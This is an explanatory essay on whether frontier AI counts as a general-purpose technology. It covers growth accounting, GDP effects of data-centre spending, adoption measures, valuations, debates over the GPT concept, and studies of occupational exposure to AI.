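# Frontier AI as a general-purpose technology: uses, diffusion, productivity and valuations

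## The claim and the measures needed to test it

Economists call a technology general-purpose if most of the economy uses it, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Steam power, electricity and the computer are the standard examples. Many economists and investors think artificial intelligence is one too. They mostly mean frontier AI, which consists of the most capable general AI models available at a given time, such as Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, and the products built on them.

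In late 2026, investors are paying as if the gains from AI were assured, but the productivity statistics look much as they did before. According to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, is worth about $3.6 trillion, and Anthropic passed $1 trillion when it listed its shares in November. Output per hour in US nonfarm businesses rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is close to its long-run average. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a US Federal Reserve note by Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), likewise reports that financial markets respond strongly to news about AI, while data on output and jobs show few signs of a broad transformation.

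The gap has a precedent. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Messer (2026) applies the line to AI in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*. US productivity growth picked up about a decade after Solow wrote this, so weak figures today neither refute nor support the optimists. Share prices are also a poor match for productivity data because they reflect expected profits at particular companies, which can move separately from a country's output per hour.

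### Four claims that often travel together

The optimistic case for AI combines four claims:

1. Frontier AI is a general-purpose technology.
2. Its uses have no clear ceiling, so that new ones keep appearing as the models improve.
3. It will raise productivity substantially across the economy.
4. Its makers will keep enough of the gain, as profit, to justify the prices investors pay for them.

Each can be true while the next is false. Steam engines spread through mines, mills, railways and ships, and engineers improved them for more than a century. But nearly all their uses involved supplying motion or heat, and once electric motors and internal combustion did that more cheaply, demand for steam in those jobs shrank. AI could likewise reach every industry and still run out of new uses, if the remaining work were mostly physical or needed a person who can be held responsible for it.

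The uses of AI could grow without limit and still not raise productivity. People might keep finding new ways to use it for games, companionship and planning holidays. They would presumably enjoy this, but it would not raise output per hour of paid work.

AI could raise productivity a lot without enriching the companies that develop it. If five developers sell models that customers regard as interchangeable, each can win business by undercutting the others, and the price falls towards the cost of running the models. Accountants, hospitals and factories become more productive, and most of the benefit goes to them, their workers and their customers.

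A later claim can still be true if an earlier one is false. A developer could earn enough to justify its share price from a narrow product that a few industries pay a lot for. It could also earn enough by taking revenue from older software companies, which might hardly raise national productivity.

Economists who study AI keep these questions separate. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI appears to have the features of a general-purpose technology. They find that its effect on aggregate productivity has been small so far, but think large effects are likely later. Their first judgement does not prove that large effects will follow, which still needs evidence.

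### Output per hour and what lies behind it

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It can rise because workers have better tools, because they are more skilled, or because firms find a better way to combine the same tools and people. Economists try to isolate the last of these with total factor productivity (TFP), the growth in output that measured growth in labour and capital does not explain.

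The method, called growth accounting, goes back to Solow, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology*, a chapter of the agency's handbook, sets out the version that US statisticians use. Output depends on capital, on labour and on a technology term that multiplies both. Statisticians measure the growth of output, subtract the growth of capital and labour (each weighted by its share of total income), and call the remainder TFP growth. Rearranged to explain output per hour, the identity is:

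growth in output per hour ≈ (capital's share × growth in capital per hour) + (labour's share × growth in workforce skill) + TFP growth

In a hypothetical economy, capital receives 40% of income and labour 60%. In one year output grows 3% and hours worked grow 1%, so output per hour grows about 2%. The stock of machines, buildings and software grows 3.5%, which is 2.5% more capital per hour. Multiplied by capital's share of 0.4, that contributes 1 percentage point. Workforce skill rises 0.5%, which contributes 0.3 points when multiplied by labour's share of 0.6. The remaining 0.7 points are TFP growth. The real figures for 2025 are similar. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) splits growth of 2.2% into 0.9 points from capital, 0.4 from skill and 0.8 from TFP, with a small difference from rounding.

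If AI makes every firm in the imaginary economy slightly better at its work, with no extra machines or hours, output might grow 3.5% instead of 3%. Output per hour would then grow 2.5%, the capital and skill terms would not change, and TFP growth would rise from 0.7 to 1.2 points. An economist who saw only these totals would know that something had improved but not that AI was the cause, because TFP is a remainder, and better management, economies of scale or a shift of resources towards more efficient firms would raise it too.

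The other terms can mislead as well. Statisticians estimate workforce skill from the age, education and sex of the people working, so the measure can rise even when nobody has learned anything. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that it rose 2.8% in 2020 because businesses shed less skilled workers in the pandemic. If AI led firms to hire fewer beginners, the skill term would probably rise for the same reason.

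The standard calculation of the weights also assumes competitive markets, in which each input earns what it adds to output, and constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling all inputs doubles output. Parts of the AI industry fit the first assumption poorly. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) describes the main segments of AI hardware as oligopolies, where high barriers to entry let a few firms earn high margins. This may matter little for the economy as a whole, but it is a reason not to read much into a tenth of a percentage point.

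### Building data centres and using them

AI companies need many data centres, which are buildings full of servers, to train and run their models. Building one raises gross domestic product (GDP) straight away, because spending on new equipment and structures counts towards GDP as investment. This increase happens whether or not AI later makes anyone more productive.

GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and exports, minus imports. Imports are subtracted because the other items include goods made abroad, and GDP is meant to cover only domestic production. Suppose a company spends $9 billion on a data centre in the United States. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that servers account for roughly two-thirds of the cost of a modern facility. If the company imports all the servers, investment rises by $9 billion, imports rise by $6 billion, and GDP rises by the $3 billion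 spent on construction, cooling, power equipment and other domestic work. These entries would be the same even if the finished data centre had no customers.

The import share is large enough to change estimates of how much the boom adds to growth. Carpinelli and colleagues found that technology investment contributed more than one percentage point to annualised US growth in the first quarter of 2025 before they subtracted technology imports, and almost 0.3 points afterwards. A year later the net effect was bigger. Soto and his co-authors put the contribution of AI-related spending at about 0.73 points in the first quarter of 2026, when the economy grew at a rate of 2.1%, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026); net imports of computers and parts alone subtracted 0.45 points. For the third quarter, the economist Menzie Chinn found in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures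 and Imports, Revised* (2026) that the contributions of investment and imports roughly cancelled out. These estimates use different categories of spending, and none fully isolates AI, because an ordinary office computer falls under the same heading as an AI server.

Construction also takes labour, so a building boom adds to both output and hours worked, and can lift GDP while leaving output per hour about the same. Once the servers are running, they join the capital stock and raise capital per hour. Labour productivity may then rise through the capital term of the identity, with TFP unchanged.

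The effect of AI service sales on GDP depends on who buys the services. A household's chatbot subscription counts directly as consumption, and a sale to a foreign company counts directly as an export. Computing that a developer buys to train a new model also counts directly, as investment, if the developer's accounts record it as research. But when an American firm buys a subscription for its staff, national accountants treat it as an intermediate input, like electricity or paper, and subtract it when they calculate what the firm itself has produced.

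If a law firm pays $1 million a year for AI and produces the same legal work with the same staff, the AI company's sales rise by $1 million, the law firm's contribution to GDP falls by $1 million, and the total does not change. GDP rises only if the firm gets more done, or needs fewer people for the same work and those people produce something elsewhere. The productivity claim is about this gain, which is the slowest of the effects to arrive. Carpinelli and colleagues write that AI "shows up first not as a productivity boost but as spending". They expect sales of services from the new data centres to add about as much to GDP as the investment has. If they are right, AI could support growth for some time after construction slows, but that growth would not show how much its users had gained.

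Even a real gain among users may be hard to find in the accounts. Soto and colleagues point out that statisticians can misattribute it to capital instead of TFP, or the reverse. It may also appear in industries that buy AI rather than produce it, where the accounts don't identify AI as the source.

### Adoption, intensity and diffusion

Surveys measure the use of AI in ways that are easy to confuse. Adoption is whether a person or firm uses AI at all. Intensity of use is how often adopters use it and for how much of their work. Diffusion is the increase in adoption and intensity over time.

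The US Census Bureau's business survey reports the share of firms that used AI in the previous two weeks. A firm where one employee used a chatbot once in that period to edit an email counts as an adopter, just like a firm that has rebuilt its customer service around AI. Headline adoption rates are therefore a poor measure of how intensively firms use AI. Soto and colleagues say that use remains shallow even where many firms report using it.

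A country where every worker uses AI could gain less than one where half the workforce uses it heavily. As a rough illustration, suppose half of all workers use AI for a tenth of their working hours, and it saves them a quarter of the time that work would otherwise take. The whole workforce then saves 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.25, or 1.25%, of its hours. If every worker used AI this much, the saving would double to 2.5%. If adoption stayed at half but those workers used AI for half of their hours, the saving would rise to 6.25%.

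The calculation may overstate the gain because it assumes that people spend the time they save on equally valuable work. It also measures a change in the level of productivity, whereas the official figures are growth rates. A 1.25% gain that builds up evenly over five years adds about a quarter of a percentage point to annual growth during those years, and nothing afterwards unless use deepens or the tools improve. An effect of that size could easily be undetectable in quarterly productivity figures.

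### What a company is worth and what its customers gain

A company's market value is its share price multiplied by the number of its shares. In principle, it is what investors will pay today for the profits they expect the company to make, with distant and uncertain profits counting for less. It does not measure how useful the company's products are.

Economists measure customers' gains with consumer surplus, the difference between the most a buyer would have paid for something and what she paid. For example, a subscriber who would pay up to $100 a month for an AI assistant but gets it for $20 has a surplus of $80. If serving her costs the developer $15, the developer makes $5. The assistant then creates $85 of benefit a month beyond its running cost, and the developer keeps about 6% of it. GDP includes the $20 she paid but not her surplus. When the buyer is a business, the equivalent gain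 is lower costs or better output, and competition may force the business to pass some of it on to its own customers.

If a rival then forces the price down to $16, the subscriber's surplus rises to $84 and the developer's profit falls to $1. The assistant is as useful as before and its users are better off, but a shareholder who had counted on $5 a month has lost most of the investment's value. Statisticians often infer the output of service industries from revenue, and Soto and colleagues warn that falling prices can distort this measure. Unless the price index reflects the full cut, the developer will appear to have produced less.

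Market value can rise without benefiting customers. If the rival failed and the developer raised its price to $60, its profit would rise to $45 a month and the subscriber's surplus would fall to $40. Investors would value the developer's shares more highly, even though the assistant could do no more than before.

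## What makes a technology general-purpose

The standard three-part definition comes from a 1995 paper by the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, *General Purpose Technologies: "Engines of Growth"?* They argued that a few technologies seem to drive whole eras of growth. The first two parts of the definition are wide use, or "potential for pervasive use in a wide range of sectors", and continuing improvement, or "technological dynamism" (quoted in Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*).

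Bresnahan and Trajtenberg called the third part innovational complementarities. An improvement in the core technology makes research more productive in the industries that use it, so those industries invent more. Their example was the electric motor. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a central shaft, belts carried the power to the machines, and those that needed the most power had to stand closest to the shaft. Once each machine had its own motor, managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work. Part of the gain came from saving energy, and the rest depended on people working out new layouts and machine tools, which economists call co-invention.

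### Why both sides invest too little

In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, one sector improves the core technology and many others develop applications for it. Improvements to the core make applications more worthwhile to develop. More applications mean more customers for the core, which makes further improvements more worthwhile. Agrawal and colleagues regard this loop as what separates general-purpose technologies from other useful ones.

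The loop can run too slowly, or never start, because each side pays for its own research and collects only part of the benefit. Suppose a firm could develop a better electric motor, and ten industries could redesign their machinery around it. Each redesign would be worth $12 million, but would cost $4 million in five of the industries and $10 million in the other five, where the machinery is more complicated. The firm charges every industry the same price. Once it has a design, making the motors costs almost nothing.

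If the firm charges each industry $2 million, all ten can afford to redesign, and the firm collects $20 million. At $8 million, only the five low-cost industries redesign, but the firm collects $40 million, so it charges $8 million. The other five don't redesign, although each redesign would have created $12 million of value for $10 million of work.

The firm may never develop the motor. If development costs $45 million, the motor and all ten redesigns would together cost $115 million and create $120 million of value. But no single price would bring the firm more than $40 million, which is less than it would spend on development.

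Raising the firm's share of the gain, for instance with stronger patents, would encourage it to improve the motor but discourage the industries from redesigning their machines, and lowering its share would do the opposite. The industries also depend on one another, because each redesign increases motor sales, which helps pay for a better motor that all ten can use. No industry counts that benefit to the others when deciding whether to redesign. A single owner of the motor firm and all ten industries would count all the benefits, but nobody owns most of an economy. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg concluded that independent firms would tend to innovate too little and too late.

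### A stricter definition

Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar proposed a more demanding definition in their book *Economic Transformations* (2005). *Position* (2023), a critique of common claims about language models, lists their four conditions. The technology must be a single, recognisable thing, come to be used across most of the economy, have many different uses, and have many spillover effects, meaning effects on the value of other technologies. The first condition rules out loose families such as "digital technology". The third rules out technologies that are widely used for only one purpose, such as the light bulb.

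The three economists later revised this. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, list six characteristics:

1. The technology develops together with others that support it.
2. It makes further inventions possible.
3. Some of those inventions transform the economy, and often politics and society.
4. It has no close substitutes.
5. It has a wide range of applications.
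6. It starts out crude and improves.

They also relaxed the requirement that a technology have many uses. A technology with one broad function can qualify if most of the economy uses it, so the printing press and the three-masted sailing ship both qualify.

The fourth characteristic is the most disputed. Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023), in *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*, reject it because almost every general-purpose technology has substitutes of some kind. They note that everyone counts electricity as one, yet gas companies competed hard with electricity companies for household customers in the 1930s. Bekar and his co-authors have a partial answer, which is that nothing can replace electricity in a computer or a radio. But this makes the condition much weaker, because a technology then needs only some uses without a substitute.

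Bekar and colleagues deliberately left productivity out of their six characteristics. Other economists include a long-lasting effect on the whole economy in the definition, but Bekar and colleagues object that nobody could then ask whether general-purpose technologies have such effects, because any technology without them would be excluded. They cite the laser, which shops, hospitals and observatories use and which made many inventions possible, but which fitted easily into existing ways of working and caused no obvious disruption to the economy as a whole.

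### Why the effect on growth can last

An ordinary innovation adds to productivity growth only while it spreads. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) gives the light bulb as an example. Electric light helped people see better and have fewer accidents, but once nearly every workplace had it, it stopped adding to growth.

A general-purpose technology can keep adding to growth because it prompts a series of further innovations whose effects overlap. Suppose each innovation raises output per hour by 2%, spread evenly over ten years. A single innovation then adds 0.2 percentage points to annual growth for a decade and nothing afterwards. If the core technology prompts a new one every five years, two are always spreading at once after the first five years, and together they add 0.4 points a year until new ones stop coming. Improvements in the core technology also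 help, because a cheaper or better motor, for example, is worth installing in more places.

The line between the two kinds of innovation is less sharp than the example suggests. Baily and colleagues mention in a footnote that demand for electric light led to central power stations, so even the light bulb prompted some further invention.

The boost to growth from a general-purpose technology eventually fades. Bekar and colleagues describe a simulation by Carlaw and Lipsey in which existing general-purpose technologies keep improving but no new ones arrive. Both the improvements and the applications run into diminishing returns, and growth slows and eventually stops. If new general-purpose technologies arrive, growth recovers. In that model, new technologies mainly keep growth from fading, so growth can stay steady after a powerful one arrives if it would otherwise have slowed.

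### Inventions in the method of invention

Some technologies affect growth by making research more productive. Such a tool or technique is called an invention in the method of invention. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) groups these inventions by whether they improve observation, analysis, communication or the organisation of research. The compound microscope, for example, improved observation. Few factories or households had any use for one, but it let biologists see things they could not otherwise have studied.

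In 1957, the economist Zvi Griliches described hybrid corn as a method of breeding rather than a single better seed. Seed producers could repeat the method to develop a good variety for each farming region. *Deep Learning in Science* (2020) points out that the method was not general, because it worked only for breeding corn.

Both kinds of technology raise the return on research. Electricity did so by giving engineers more things worth inventing, such as the refrigerator and the vacuum cleaner, while a microscope reduces the work needed to make a given discovery. If a new instrument raises a laboratory's output from ten useful discoveries a year to twelve, the laboratory gets two extra discoveries every year it keeps up that rate. Baily and his co-authors therefore expect a sustained rise in productivity growth from such inventions. This assumes that discoveries don't get harder to make as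 the easy ones run out. If they do, a better instrument may only keep the laboratory at ten a year.

A technology can be both general-purpose and a research tool, as computers are. Companies use them to run payrolls and take orders, and scientists use them to simulate molecules and analyse data. Most inventions are neither.

### Hard cases

Railways only move people and goods, so they meet a definition that requires wide use but not one that requires many uses. They did prompt invention in other industries. American meatpackers, for example, developed refrigerated wagons so that they could slaughter cattle in Chicago and sell the beef in eastern cities. Whether railways are a separate technology is less clear. Cave and colleagues recount that collieries in the north-east of England moved coal in wagons on mostly wooden rails, pulled by men or horses, and that steam engines pumped water out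 of Cornish tin mines before engineers put the engines on rails. Given that history, one could reasonably treat the railway as an application of steam.

The internal combustion engine is an easier case, and the economic historian Joel Mokyr considers it a rather obvious general-purpose technology. In a review of *Economic Transformations*, Mokyr (2006) contrasts inputs that go into many products, such as electrical power and microprocessors, with technologies that produce one output that people use in many ways. Engines are in the first group, because manufacturers build them into cars, tractors, aircraft, pumps and chainsaws. Ships, which only provide transport, and printing presses, which only reproduce information, are in the second. Mokyr thinks Lipsey and his co-authors confuse the two groups. Even engines carry a risk of double counting. A table that Baily and colleagues adapt from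 the book lists the internal combustion engine, the motor vehicle and mass production separately, although much of the engine's economic effect came through motor vehicles, and Henry Ford's assembly line made cars.

The same table lists the computer and the internet separately, while *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) treats information technology as one technology. *Position* notes that technologies sit inside other technologies, so one technology's dependence on another isn't enough to make them a single technology. The internet could not exist without computers, but computers could not exist without electricity either, and nobody counts computers and electricity as one technology.

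The cost that each technology lowers is a better guide. Agrawal and colleagues cite research that links computers to a fall in the cost of arithmetic and the internet to a fall in the cost of communication. Treating the internet as separate from computers is useful for predicting who will adopt it and why. It is much less useful for measuring the internet's contribution to growth, because a firm needs computers to use the internet and the gains from the two are hard to tell apart. AI raises the same problem, and Agrawal and colleagues leave open whether it is a new general-purpose technology or an extension of information technology.

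The felt-tip pen is widely used but is not a general-purpose technology. Offices, schools, hospitals and warehouses use felt-tip pens for many purposes, but the pens have improved only modestly and have led to few further inventions, such as the dry-erase whiteboard. Bekar and colleagues exclude the pen because it has close substitutes, but the 1995 definition already excludes it because it has prompted so little invention.

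Mokyr's example of the screw is a harder case. Almost every machine contains screws, so they should do well by the standard of usefulness to other technologies, yet Lipsey and his co-authors left them off their list. Their later paper excludes screws, like pens, because something else would serve in each use. A rivet or a weld can often replace a screw, but gas can also replace electricity for cooking, so the exclusion depends on the disputed condition about substitutes. A better reason, based on the 1995 definition, is that screws have long been cheap and good enough for most purposes, and improving them further now opens up few new inventions. That was less true when accurate screws were new, so a technology may stop being general-purpose as it matures.

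### Can anyone recognise one in advance?

One objection is that economists apply the label with hindsight, after a technology has already succeeded. Bekar and colleagues largely accept this. In their view, the electronic computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one by 1990, but no single moment marks the change. They think people could see the potential of biotechnology and nanotechnology early on, whereas the spread of computers and the internet came as a surprise. They describe hydrogen fuel cells as having many of the right characteristics but being too inefficient, at least when they wrote, to spread through the economy. Applying the criteria to a young technology therefore involves a forecast.

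It is also unclear what evidence would show that a technology is not general-purpose. Bekar and colleagues discuss a 2004 study in which Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas used patents to test whether electricity is. If electricity prompted inventions in many fields, patents from many fields should cite electrical patents. But electrical patents received fewer citations than patents in other categories, and from a narrower range of fields. Moser and Nicholas concluded that electricity did not meet the usual definitions of a general-purpose technology.

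The reply is convincing on this test. An inventor who patents a washing machine has no reason to cite the patents behind electric power, and factory owners did not patent many of the changes they made to their layouts. But Bekar and colleagues go further, arguing that a failure to find the six characteristics proves a technology lacks them only if someone can list all its uses, as with the felt-tip pen. This is sound logic, but it protects the concept from most of the evidence that might count against it. It would be more useful to treat a long search that finds few dependent inventions as evidence against the label, though not as proof.

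### Do the lists need to agree?

Jovanovic and Rousseau call electricity and information technology perhaps the two most important general-purpose technologies so far. Some scholars recognise only two or three since the Industrial Revolution, while Baily and colleagues adapt a table with sixteen examples, starting with the domestication of plants. Critics see this disagreement as a sign that the category is arbitrary.

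Bekar and colleagues answer that technologies range continuously from very specific to very general, and that general-purpose technologies are those at the general extreme. Economists similarly distinguish competitive industries from oligopolies, although no exact number of firms separates the two. Mokyr thinks squabbles over definitions are inevitable, and that how people use a definition matters more than its wording.

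That is a fair defence of the concept, but the choice of list still affects any lessons drawn from it. A short list provides only two or three cases from which to judge what usually happens, while a long one includes sailing ships and lean production, which have little in common with software.

### Does economic history need the concept?

The economic historian Alexander Field doubts that his field needs the concept of a general-purpose technology (GPT), a question he raised in the title of his paper *Does Economic History Need GPTs?* In remarks from a 2011 book that Bekar and colleagues quote, he points out that a single-purpose invention such as the cotton gin can have large effects on productivity, while an invention with many uses can have very small ones. If so, historians may learn little about how much a technology mattered from how general it was. Field also thinks the approach encourages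 bad history. He considers the steam turbine the critical step towards commercial electric power, whereas economists had singled out the dynamo as the invention that made electric power possible, although engineers had worked on dynamos for decades.

Bekar and colleagues reply that they never claimed that only general-purpose technologies have large effects. They concede that earlier work, including their own, put too much weight on a single machine, the dynamo. They now define a general-purpose technology as a whole body of knowledge, such as how to generate and distribute electricity, which grows over time and has no single starting date. This definition answers the complaint about the dynamo, but it makes it harder to say what each technology includes.

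Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?*, also challenge the theory. They compared the use of electricity in manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan, and found no general boost to productivity as electric power spread. The gains varied widely between countries. These findings contradict models such as Helpman and Trajtenberg's in *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, in which productivity grows slowly or falls while firms develop what the new technology needs, and then picks up.

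Bekar and colleagues respond that only some models, mostly early ones, make a surge inevitable. In Carlaw and Lipsey's simulations, the arrival of a general-purpose technology has no consistent link with faster or slower growth, because several are usually in use at different stages and their effects often cancel out. This makes the concept compatible with the evidence on electricity, but it also means that economists cannot predict a surge just from knowing that a technology is general-purpose. They would need to know more about the particular technology and the economy adopting it.

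Field also asks whether the histories of steam, electricity and computing are similar enough to belong in one category. Bekar and colleagues say that all three share the six characteristics, and that economists need a category like this to model technology as more than a single number. Both positions can be right, since a category that is useful in a growth model may not help a historian of steam much.

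Most research on general-purpose technologies looks at what they have in common, especially the cost of co-invention. Agrawal and colleagues argue that the differences also matter in practice, because a technology that supplies power, like steam, benefits different firms from one that supplies communication, like the internet. They return to a 2005 study by Chris Forman, Avi Goldfarb and Shane Greenstein of internet use at 86,879 US business establishments in 2000. Advanced systems for running operations within an establishment were more common in big cities, where firms can more easily find the specialists needed to set them up. Email and web browsing were more common in less populated areas, where businesses are further from customers and suppliers and gain more from cheap communication.

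Water-powered mills had to stand beside fast-flowing rivers, often far from towns. With steam engines, factory owners no longer needed to build near rivers and moved production into the growing industrial cities.

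## Whether frontier AI meets the definition

Economists began testing AI against the definition before chatbots became popular. In *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?*, Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2022) used online job advertisements from 2010 to 2019 to compare 21 emerging technologies, including blockchain, 3D printing and quantum computing. Firms usually need people who understand a new technology before they can do much with it, so job advertisements can reveal their plans earlier than patents do.

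They measured each part of the 1995 definition. For wide use, they used a Gini coefficient to measure how evenly a technology's job advertisements were spread across industries. The coefficient is 0 for a perfectly even spread and close to 1 if a single industry has nearly all the advertisements. For continuing improvement, they counted the research jobs that mentioned the technology and calculated what share of its advertisements were for research. For further invention, they calculated the Gini coefficient for research jobs alone. If a technology prompts invention in many industries, those industries should be hiring researchers who know it.

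Machine learning, the family of methods behind today's AI models, came at or near the top throughout, along with related skills such as data science. By 2019 this group also looked more general-purpose than telecommunications, which other economists had already put in that category. But as Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge, a ranking can't show that the top entry qualifies, because nobody knows how high a general-purpose technology must score. The ranking also covers an older kind of AI. In the 2010s firms mostly used machine learning for narrow predictions, such as which advertisement a person would click on, whereas one frontier model can draft a contract, write software and describe a photograph.

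### How much work AI could speed up

Most later research on breadth measures exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could in principle speed up or perform. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, set the pattern. They started from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that divides about 1,000 occupations into some 19,000 tasks. Human raters and GPT-4, an OpenAI model, then judged whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering the quality. There were three possible answers:

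- **No exposure:** the model would save less than half the time, or make the result worse.
- **Direct exposure:** a chatbot alone could halve the time.
- **Exposure with extra software:** the model could halve the time only if someone built further software on top of it.

A job's exposure score depends on how heavily tasks that need extra software count. An occupation with 20 equally important tasks might have 4 that are directly exposed, 8 that need extra software and 8 that are unexposed. Its exposure is 20% if the software tasks count for nothing, 40% if they count half and 60% if they count in full. Eloundou and colleagues mostly counted them as half.

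On that basis, about 80% of US workers were in jobs with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in jobs with at least half exposed. By the human ratings, 3% of workers had more than half of their tasks exposed to a chatbot alone, but up to 49% had half or more exposed when all possible software was counted in full. Eloundou and colleagues concluded that language models had the traits of a general-purpose technology, though in 2023 much of that exposure depended on software that nobody had built yet.

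The raters knew language models well but had first-hand knowledge of few of the occupations, which the paper lists as a fundamental limitation. Barbers came out as fairly exposed, a curious result which the paper attributes to weighting important and unimportant tasks too similarly.

### What later measures changed

Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, studied what people did with AI rather than what it might do. They took 200,000 US conversations with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot from the first nine months of 2024 and used another AI model to match them to 332 work activities, such as responding to customers' questions. An occupation scored highly if people often used Copilot for its activities, and Copilot usually completed the task and could handle a fair part of the activity.

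Nearly every kind of job involves handling some information, so most occupations overlapped at least partly with what people used Copilot for. Interpreters, writers and sales representatives scored near the top, and forestry workers near the bottom. The scores correlated at 0.73 with the 2023 exposure ratings, so those predictions were broadly right about which jobs AI suits. Use also became more varied, with 20 kinds of goal accounting for three-quarters of users' activity in the first month and 28 in the last. New users probably explain this change, because another analysis of Copilot data found that individuals narrowed their range of tasks over the same period.

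Such records also reflect who uses each product. When Yin and Ogut (2026) changed only the platform that supplied the data in *Who Uses AI?*, the estimated effect of AI on employment changed by a factor of 1.9, and one vendor's consumer and business channels gave effects in opposite directions. A task's absence from the records also doesn't show that AI can't do it. For example, Eloundou and colleagues rated authorising repeat prescriptions at a pharmacy as fully exposed. Anthropic (2026) agrees that a model could speed this up, but has not seen its own model, Claude, doing it.

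The predicted ratings also depend on which model produces them. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave several newer models the 2023 instructions and identical tasks. Average exposure ranged from 14% to 51% depending on the model, according to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, and the share of occupations at high risk ranged from 3% to 51%. When Yin and colleagues used the ratings to estimate AI's effect on employment by county, one model's ratings produced a significant negative effect and another's an insignificant positive one. They also object that the approach is circular because it uses AI to measure AI's reach.

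Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, rated the tasks again with seven models and updated instructions, adjusted the result to match observed use of Claude, and counted the US workers in occupations scoring above 0.5. They found more or fewer exposed workers than the 2023 ratings give, depending on the credit given for extra software.

| Credit for tasks that need extra software | 2023 ratings (millions of workers) | New index (millions of workers) |
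|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 8.6 |
| Half | 36.2 | 30.1 |
| Full | 74.1 | 45.0 |

Mouchel and colleagues argue that the right credit cannot be determined from data, because it depends on how much unrealised potential one wants to count as exposure today. That is a good reason to distrust any single figure, including the 19%.

The disagreement between these studies is a much weaker reason to doubt that AI is broadly useful, because they disagree mainly about how much of each job AI could change. Even the lowest average in the Northwestern comparison is about one task in seven. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025), which required a time saving of only 25%, found some exposure in nearly all British jobs and heavy exposure in a minority. Actual use looks similar. Half of American workers had used AI at work by the end of 2025, but only 13% used it daily, according to a Gallup survey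 that Baily and colleagues cite.

### Better results and cheaper results

AI models have improved enormously, partly because developers have spent more on them. Baily and colleagues point out that productivity rises only if people get more done for the same cost. A developer that doubles a model's test score by spending ten times as much on computing may not have become more efficient at building models.

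Early progress relied heavily on making models larger. OpenAI's models grew from 117 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) in 2018 to 175 billion in 2020.

Developers have also learned to do more with the same computing power. Baily and colleagues report that better algorithms halved the cost of training a model of a given size about every eight months through 2024, a fall of roughly 65% a year. Chips improved more slowly, with computing per dollar rising about 27% a year. A $349 graphics processor performed 0.3 trillion calculations a second in 2007, and a $299 one performed 15.1 trillion in 2024. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, introduced in 2024, roughly quadrupled the text a model could produce per second for similar electricity use.

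Such savings can add up. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that combined several efficient techniques. According to Baily and colleagues, R1 performed about as well as the leading models of the time and cost far less.

Spending more on AI can be worthwhile even when it makes each answer more expensive. Many recent models work through a problem at length before they reply, which uses more computing. Suppose a firm has 100 problems, and each one that AI fails to solve goes to an expert who charges $200. A quick model costs $1 a problem and solves 60, so the firm pays $100 for AI and $8,000 for the expert. A slower model costs $10 a problem and solves 80, so the firm pays $1,000 for AI and $4,000 for the expert. Its total bill falls from $8,100 to $5,000, although the AI cost per solved problem rises from $1.67 to $12.50. This assumes the firm can easily tell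 which answers are wrong. If the expert has to check all 100, most of the saving disappears.

### Inventions in the industries that use AI

Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, has already led to many new products. Baily and colleagues count ChatGPT as one, because its chat window gave wider access to models that people had previously reached through programming tools or specialist websites. Their other examples include Google's NotebookLM, which turns documents into interactive discussions, and software that connects AI models to robots. They also list agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps, such as booking medical appointments and submitting insurance claims. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code can read and change a program's files and test the result, whereas earlier assistants suggested individual lines of code.

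Most of these came from AI developers and other technology companies, whereas in the 1995 model the most important inventions come from the industries that adopt the technology. A chat window makes AI easier to use, as a standard plug did for electricity, but factory owners still had to rearrange their machines.

Timothy Bresnahan, one of the two economists behind that model, doubts that enough of this is happening. *What innovation paths for AI to become a GPT?* (Bresnahan, 2024) argues that early commercial uses of AI were narrow but extremely profitable, and that they succeeded where firms did not first need a digital transformation, meaning rebuilding the business around software and data. Every path he sees to wider use requires such a transformation. At a conference in August 2024, he called American use of AI "extremely deep and extremely narrow", according to the transcript in the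 Technology Policy Institute's *The Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He said that a couple of dozen companies, led by the owners of Google and Facebook, had impressive applications. About 6% of companies, most of which had gone digital before AI came along, had an AI application that their management knew of, while at the rest somebody might be experimenting with a chatbot.

Carol Corrado, an economist on the same panel, explained why the successful firms are hard to copy. Competitors can get the same AI techniques almost free, but if an application depends on a company's own data about its customers or deliveries, they have to assemble similar data themselves, which is expensive.

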